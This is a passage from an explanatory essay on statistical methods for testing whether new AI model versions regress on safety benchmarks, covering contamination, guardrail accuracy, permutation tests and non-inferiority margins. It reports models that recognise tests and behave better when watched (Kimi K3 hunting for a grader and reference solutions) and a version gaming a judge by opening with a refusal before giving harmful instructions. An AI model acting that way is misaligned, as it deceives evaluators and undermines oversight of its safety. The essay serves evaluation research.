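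The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and none could solve MATH problems without the leak. That may be why their gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, whereas most of the gain in the CleanScore experiments carried over to new wordings. The thresholds of 10 and 100 copies are unlikely to hold for a large model, but there is no obvious reason why the number of copies would stop mattering.

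Exposure can also differ when the training data are identical. *Benchmark Contamination* includes cases where an agent finds the answers during the test, in leftover files or on the web. Whether it finds them depends on the run, so a new version that searches better may find answers that its predecessor missed.

### Guardrail models on public and new prompts

The evidence so far comes from tests of ability, where a leak often includes the correct answer. For safety prompts, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrail models, which detect harmful requests so that a system can block them. Young used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and wrote 145 new ones. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones for Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the public prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B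 fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Part of the reported gap comes from a different mix of prompts. According to the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that lets almost everything through scores well on harmless prompts, so its overall accuracy falls when they make up a smaller share of the set. The last two columns below estimate accuracy on harmful prompts alone, assuming each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

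| Model | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard's drop of 26 points shrinks to about 3, while Qwen3Guard's remains very large. But the new prompts were also subtler, so Qwen3Guard's drop doesn't measure a leak. One public prompt is a request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, while in one of the new prompts a user who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A classifier that had seen neither prompt could easily flag the first and miss the second. Young acknowledges that differences between the public and new prompts could explain the gap without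 any memorisation, and that the new prompts may favour attack styles Young expected to succeed.

The two Granite models, both from IBM, come closest to a comparison of versions. Version 3.3 was 29 points more accurate than version 3.2 on the public prompts and 3 points (four prompts) less accurate on the new ones. This pattern would appear if only version 3.3 had been exposed to the public prompts, and a paired test on those prompts would show only a large improvement. But version 3.3 is also a bigger model, and training that taught it to recognise blatant attacks in general would have the same effect. An evaluator would need new prompts as blatant as the public ones to tell these explanations apart.

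### Which way a safety leak pushes the score

A leaked maths problem usually raises the exposed model's score, but a leaked safety prompt may make the exposed version look either safer or less safe, depending on what leaked with the prompt.

If the prompt appears in safety training with a refusal, the exposed version will tend to refuse it. The earlier calculations assumed this case. If the prompt comes from a collection of successful jailbreaks, it may come with the harmful answer, and the exposed version may become more likely to give that answer unless later safety training prevents this. A prompt that leaks alone, for instance in a published benchmark file, gives the model no answer to copy. It may have no effect, or it may help the model recognise the prompt as part of a test.

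The scoring rule can also leak, as seems to have happened with K3.1 Pro. If an automatic judge passes any answer that opens with a refusal, a version that has learned this rule could open with a refusal, give the harmful instructions anyway, and still pass.

This uncertainty makes the effect of a leak harder to bound. An apparent regression could come from refusals that leaked to the old version or from harmful answers that leaked to the new one, so an evaluator has to consider both. The effects can also cancel. If the new version learned to refuse 50 leaked prompts and comply with another 50, the average might not change, although many items would be discordant.

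To measure these effects separately, a developer could train three copies of one model on the same safety prompts, with refusals for the first copy, harmful answers for the second and no answers for the third. The developer would then compare each with a copy not trained on the prompts. The controlled leaks in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* and CleanScore used maths and science questions, so they don't show these effects for safety prompts.

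### When a model recognises a test

A version may also behave better on a benchmark because it detects that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the prompts. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, published in July 2026, reports on 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on biology tasks. K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even where there was none, which the testers had not noticed in any other model. It also put a lot of effort into trying to work out the reference solution and what the test's author wanted.

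The biology results show that a model can bring up grading often enough to matter if its behaviour changes as a result, though they do not show that K3 behaves more safely when it suspects a test. K3 stated a hidden rule on only 1 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, so a model can bring up grading often while showing little sign of having seen the test.

A model that recognises prompts as tests would affect a regression test much as a leak would. Suppose a new version fails 15% of requests in ordinary use, but recognises a random third of the benchmark prompts as tests and answers all of those safely. Its failure rate on the benchmark is then 10%, the same as if a third of the items had leaked to it. After a leak, the new version would still fail 15% of fresh prompts, and the gap would reveal the problem. But a version that recognises tests would fail only 10% of fresh prompts if they looked as much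 like tests as the old ones, so comparing reused and fresh items would not reveal the problem. The evaluator would need prompts that resemble ordinary use, such as the user conversations that OpenAI resampled for GPT-5.4.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Developers could publish an exposure report for each version. *Benchmark Contamination* proposes a short form to accompany every score, with fields that include contamination controls and whether the evaluator has regenerated the items. "Unknown" is a valid entry. But in an audit of 41 documents from developers and researchers, none covered all five types of contamination the paper distinguishes. The two outside readers who classified the documents often disagreed, mostly about when a category applied rather than what a document stated. Their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

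For a regression test, the report would have to cover both versions and list the affected items, along with any refusals, harmful answers or scoring rules that leaked with them. The Kimi results suggest that it should also cover post-training data, which a search of the pre-training text would miss.

Outsiders could check such reports if benchmark authors marked their items. The misspelled "examble" served as a mark by accident. A deliberate version would work as follows:

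1. The author writes each prompt in two wordings that differ in an arbitrary detail, such as the name of a town.
2. A coin toss decides which wording the author publishes, and the other stays secret.
3. After training, someone with access to the model's probabilities checks which wording the model finds more likely.

If the model has never seen the items, it prefers the published wording with probability 1/2, however natural or odd either town's name is, because the coin toss had nothing to do with the model. The number of matches therefore follows the same coin-toss distribution as in the sign test. With 200 items, 113 or more matches would be significant at the 5% level. If 20% of the items had leaked and the model always preferred the published wording of those, there would be 120 matches on average, and the test would detect the leak about 88% of the time. Running the test on both versions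 would show whether one had more exposure, but not whether the exposure changed their behaviour.

To measure the change in behaviour, the author could withhold a random half of the prompts from release. The evaluator would then run both versions on both halves and compare the paired differences between the halves, as in the earlier comparison of reused and fresh items. Because the split is random, the evaluator wouldn't need to know whether refusals, harmful answers or scoring rules had leaked.

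With 500 prompts in each half and the same variance as in the earlier examples, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, so one benchmark could miss an effect of 2 or 3 points. Several benchmarks together could measure it more precisely. The comparison would not detect a version that behaves better because it recognises tests, since the published and withheld prompts would look equally like tests.

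## Third dispute: which hypothesis should a release test?

Suppose two model versions answer 2,500 safety prompts that neither has seen, and the new version becomes unsafe on 56 prompts and safe on 44 others. A test for average change shows no significant regression (p = 0.14). But the data are compatible with a rise in the failure rate of up to 1.1 percentage points, so a developer could not conclude that the rise was below 1 point. If the developer ran every prompt 50 times, dozens of prompts might be reliably worse, regardless of the average change. These answers differ because they concern different hypotheses: that the versions are equally safe on average, that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin, and that the versions behave alike on every prompt.

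### No change on any item

The itemwise null, defined earlier, is the hypothesis of no change on any item. Its counterpart in randomised trials is the hypothesis that a treatment affects nobody. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) notes that many researchers agree with Jerzy Neyman, who called that hypothesis "uninteresting and academic". The itemwise null suits a rerun of the same model on different hardware, but a retrained model almost certainly violates it.

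Two studies of capability benchmarks measured how many questions models get better or worse at between versions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on two pairs of small open models. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, but the newer model did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.0%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the newer model did worse on 12.7% of the questions. In physics, Llama got worse on more questions than it improved on, and so did Qwen in law.

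Some of these changes are probably noise. Cacioli counts a change as reliable if it exceeds 1.96 times a standard error estimated for the whole benchmark. For the Llama pair, the threshold is 0.167, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten is enough. If both versions had an even chance of answering a question correctly, their totals would differ by two or more about half the time.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used more runs and a stricter rule. They ran each of 900 items 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items.

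| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (maths) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
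| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Where the average score rose, results still got worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items. These rates are probably higher than on most benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models answered inconsistently. Some changes are also superficial. The 3.9-point drop on IFBench from GPT-5.5 to Sol shrinks to 0.04 points when the scoring program ignores small formatting errors.

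Single runs miss many of these changes. Of the 425 Llama questions that changed reliably by Cacioli's rule, 179 (42%) showed no change when each version answered once with greedy decoding. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across their nine comparisons. Comparing one randomly chosen answer from each version showed the right direction for 207, no change for 232 and the wrong direction for 18.

Answers to safety prompts vary between runs too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small models, varying the random seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the overall verdict 92.5% of the time.

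Requiring "no change on any item" for release would have blocked every upgrade in the table. That hypothesis is more useful for finding the prompts that got worse. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes a less extreme option for randomised experiments, exact tests for the quantiles of individual effects. A benchmark version could test whether more than, say, 5% of the items got worse by a given amount.

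### Shuffling answers and flipping items

With repeated runs, an evaluator can test the itemwise null by shuffling answers within each item:

1. Run each version K times on the item and pool the 2K scores.
2. Deal the pooled scores at random into two groups of K, labelled "old" and "new".
3. Do this for every item, recompute the statistic, and repeat the whole process many times.

If the versions have the same chance of each score on an item and the answers are independent, every way of dividing that item's scores between the versions is equally likely. For each comparison, Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the scores between versions within each item 1,000 times and reran their full classification each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item counted as reliably changed, so noise alone is very unlikely to explain their results.

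Flipping whole items keeps each version's K answers together and swaps the two sets. Suppose the old version is safe in all ten runs on one prompt and the new version is unsafe in all ten, while a second prompt shows the reverse. Shuffling answers would produce the first prompt's result only once in 184,756 shuffles on average, which is very strong evidence that the versions differ. Flipping whole items detects no difference, because the two prompts' differences are +1 and −1 and their mean is zero. With one answer per version, the two procedures are the same.

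Cacioli checked the results against chance with "block-level" permutations, which appear to flip whole items. For Qwen, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse. If each of these 560 changes were equally likely to go either way, the 95th percentile for either count would be about 299, which matches the limit Cacioli reports. Such a check can show that improvements outnumber losses, but not that there are more changes than noise in the answers would produce. For Llama, Cacioli compares 321 improvements and 270 losses with a limit of 229. That limit fits the 426 changed questions in the full-benchmark results, not the 591 counted here, so the finding that both counts exceed chance is unreliable.

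### The average over a fixed set of items

A developer may accept that some items get worse as long as the average does not. For a fixed set of items, the sign-flip test is conservative, meaning it raises false alarms less often than its nominal rate and misses more real regressions.

Let δᵢ be the true change in expected harm on item i, and let vᵢ be the variance that randomness in the answers adds to the difference when each version answers once. If the versions answer K times each, the observed difference Dᵢ varies around δᵢ with variance vᵢ/K. If the items are fixed and the answers are independent, the mean difference has a variance of

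(v₁ + … + vₙ)/(Kn²)

The sign-flip test estimates this variance from the squares of the observed differences. The expected value of Dᵢ² is δᵢ² + vᵢ/K, so on average the flipped means have a variance of

(v₁ + … + vₙ)/(Kn²) + (δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/n²

The second term appears because flipping a sign reverses the real change on an item along with the noise. When the items are fixed, the real changes stay the same if the evaluator repeats the experiment, so they add nothing to the true variance.

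For example, suppose that out of 1,000 items, the new version always fails and the old one never does on 40, and the reverse holds on another 40. On a further 40, each version fails at random half the time, and on the rest the two versions never differ. With one run each, the true standard deviation of b − c is √(40 × 0.5), or 4.5, but the sign-flip test uses √(20 + 80), or 10. An alarm at the 5% level therefore requires newly unsafe items to outnumber newly safe ones by more than 16, which would happen by chance far less than 0.1% of the time.

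If 55 items, instead of 40, are always newly unsafe, the expected excess of 15 is more than three true standard deviations but only 1.4 by the test's estimate, so the test would usually miss it. Shuffling answers within items is much less conservative, because it adds δᵢ²/(2K − 1) for each item instead of δᵢ². With ten runs per version, the same excess is 5.7 standard deviations by shuffling and 1.5 by flipping.

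*On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves a related result for any sample size. In randomised experiments on matched pairs with pass/fail outcomes, the exact McNemar test keeps its nominal false-alarm rate even if the treatment helps some people and harms others, provided the average effect is zero. This guarantee can fail for graded outcomes. In one example with six pairs, a 5% test gives a false alarm 6.25% of the time. The proof relies on randomly assigning the treatment within each pair. There is no such assignment when both model versions answer every item, so the theorem does not directly cover model comparisons, though the variance argument suggests the same conclusion for large benchmarks.

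### Why reruns say little about new requests

If the evaluator instead treats the items as a random sample from a wider population, another sample would contain different real changes. With K runs per version, the variance of the mean difference becomes

[Var(δ) + v/K]/n

where v is now the average of vᵢ over the population. When the average change is zero, this equals the variance of the flipped means. The squared changes that made the sign-flip test too cautious for fixed items are exactly the allowance it needs for new requests.

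More runs reduce only the second term. In the example with 40 items changing each way, Var(δ) is 0.08 and v is 0.02. One run per version gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the population average, and an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to 0.9 points. An evaluator who pooled thousands of answers and treated them as independent could get a tiny p-value for a change that exists only on these 1,000 prompts.

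Wang measured the variation from randomness in the answers and from the choice of questions separately on capability benchmarks, and found that randomness in the answers usually adds more variation to a paired comparison. Reruns can then improve precision considerably, but they do not reduce the variation from the choice of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, also estimate accuracy on the benchmark separately from "generalized accuracy" on similar questions.

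Wang accepts that sometimes only the fixed questions matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public. The safety equivalent might be a short list of requests so dangerous that the developer cares about each one. It makes sense to rerun those requests many times and test each one separately. The evaluator needs more prompts to support a general claim that a release is no less safe.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

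Under a test of "no regression," the developer releases the new version unless the data show harm, so having less data makes the test easier to pass.

When safety failures are rare, the test is unlikely to detect a regression. Even if every discordant item is newly unsafe, the exact McNemar test needs at least five such items to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, as shown earlier, and eleven at the 0.05% level. Suppose the failure rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the two versions fail on different items. A set of 1,000 prompts would then yield, on average, three newly unsafe items and one newly safe item, and a 5% test would detect the change only about 8% of the time.

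*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) contrasts this approach with a non-inferiority test, whose null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin. In the paper's simplest example, the new model's score is 0.20 lower than the old one's, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless the harm is significant would release it 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a non-inferiority test.

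They also simulated a model with scores in 32 categories, one of which had got worse by slightly more than the margin. The "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. Releasing this model was only a small error, because the loss was 0.022 and the margin was 0.020. With only one category, the rule released the harmful model less often, in 92.7% of trials. The rate was higher with 32 because correcting for many categories meant that each had to meet a stricter threshold before it counted as harmed.

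A non-inferiority test does not need that correction if every category has to pass. A model that is too harmful in one category can get through only if the test for that category wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer still has to correct for trying several candidates.

### How many items a margin requires

To carry out a non-inferiority test, the evaluator chooses a margin Δ in advance and calculates an upper limit for the rise in the failure rate. In large samples, the limit for a 5% test is

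(b − c)/n + 1.645√(r/n)

where r is the share of discordant items. The new version passes if the limit is below Δ. Unlike in McNemar's test, concordant items count as evidence here, because they increase n. In the opening example, b − c is 12 and r is 4%, so the limit is 0.48 + 0.66 = 1.14 percentage points, and the version fails a test with a 1-point margin.

For a version whose true change is δ to pass with 80% probability, the benchmark needs about

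n = r(z + 0.84)²/(Δ − δ)²

items, where z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level and 3.29 for one at the 0.05% level. The stricter level is what remains for each test if a developer divides a 5% error budget equally among 100 releases or candidates. With a margin of 1 point and 4% of items discordant, the formula gives:

| True change in failure rate | Items needed at the 5% level | Items needed at the 0.05% level |
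|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points lower | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| None | 2,500 | 6,800 |
| 0.5 points higher | 9,900 | 27,300 |

These figures assume independent items. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for clustered data, which would suit benchmarks made up of item families. With five variants per request and a correlation of 0.5, as in an earlier example, the figure of 2,500 items would rise to about 7,400.

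An ordinary test also needs 2,500 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point rise. The two tests make different errors when the benchmark is too small. With 500 items, an ordinary 5% test passes a version that is 1 point worse about 70% of the time. A non-inferiority test passes that version only 5% of the time, but it also blocks an equally safe version 70% of the time.

When failures are very rare, a non-inferiority test can succeed with fewer items. If 299 independent prompts produce no newly unsafe answers, the evaluator can rule out a 1-point rise at the 5% level, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But a 1-point margin would allow a failure rate of 0.1% to rise to nearly 1.1%. Ruling out a rise of 0.1 points in the same way takes 2,995 prompts without a newly unsafe answer.

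### A leak can pass an unsafe version

A leak to the new version weakens the guarantee of a non-inferiority test more than that of an ordinary test. It causes an ordinary test to miss regressions, but the nominal error rate never limited how often that happens. In a non-inferiority test, the nominal rate is supposed to limit how often an unsafe version passes, and the leak makes that error more likely.

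Suppose the old version fails 10% of requests and the new one fails 11%, which is exactly at the margin. On 2,500 clean items with 4% discordant, the new version passes 5% of the time. If 5% of the items have leaked to it and it answers all of those safely, as in the earlier leak calculations, the expected difference falls from 1 point to

0.95 × 11% − 10% = 0.45 points

and it passes about 37% of the time. If 10% have leaked, it passes about 82% of the time. A version that fails 12% of requests would almost never pass on clean items, but it would pass about 92% of the time if a fifth of them had leaked. A larger benchmark makes the problem worse. With 25,000 items, a 5% leak is enough to pass the version at the margin more than 99% of the time.

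The evaluator can restore the guarantee by subtracting the largest plausible effect of the leak from the margin. A 5% leak hides up to 0.55 points here, leaving a margin of 0.45. The test would then need about 12,200 clean items, instead of 2,500, to give an equally safe version an 80% chance of passing. If the leak might be 10%, no margin remains, and even a very large benchmark could not show that an equally safe version was acceptable. A leak to the old version instead makes the test reject safe releases.

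### Are the margins arbitrary?

Critics of non-inferiority testing argue that the result depends on a margin that nobody can justify precisely. Medicine has used such tests for decades, and the US drug regulator, the FDA, explains their use in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), but the margins vary widely. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points for an AI system and compares it with the margins in three large clinical trials, which work out at about 3.5, 8 and 12 points.

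Convenience can also influence the choice of margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for comparisons of accuracy and notes that its paired comparisons cannot show anything smaller. It adds that a user for whom errors have serious consequences should choose a smaller margin, which would take more data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends fixing the margin before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement instead of choosing a round number. For a safety benchmark, the requirement could be the maximum number of additional harmful answers a developer would accept per million risky requests.

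This choice is also implicit in the ordinary test. With 500 items, 4% of them discordant, a rise must be at least 2.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer who relies on the test accepts a substantial risk of missing smaller rises, and that tolerance depends on the size of the benchmark and is never explicitly defended.

A stronger objection is that strict tests can delay releases that would improve safety. With 500 safety prompts and a 1-point margin, a version that is half a point safer than its predecessor fails the non-inferiority test about half the time, and users keep the less safe version. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejected every update, including some with higher average accuracy than the old model. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and used a very cautious bound, which together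 gave a margin of error of about 41 points. With 2,500 prompts, the version that is half a point safer would pass about 98% of the time, so the objection applies mainly to small benchmarks.

Even a well-chosen margin does not prevent a gradual decline. Ten releases that are each 0.9 points worse than the last could all pass a test with a 1-point margin, leaving the failure rate 9 points higher. Besides the comparison with a fixed early version described earlier, Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the total loss. Comparing with a fixed early version makes unequal exposure more likely, because items that leaked after that version was trained can have reached only the later ones.
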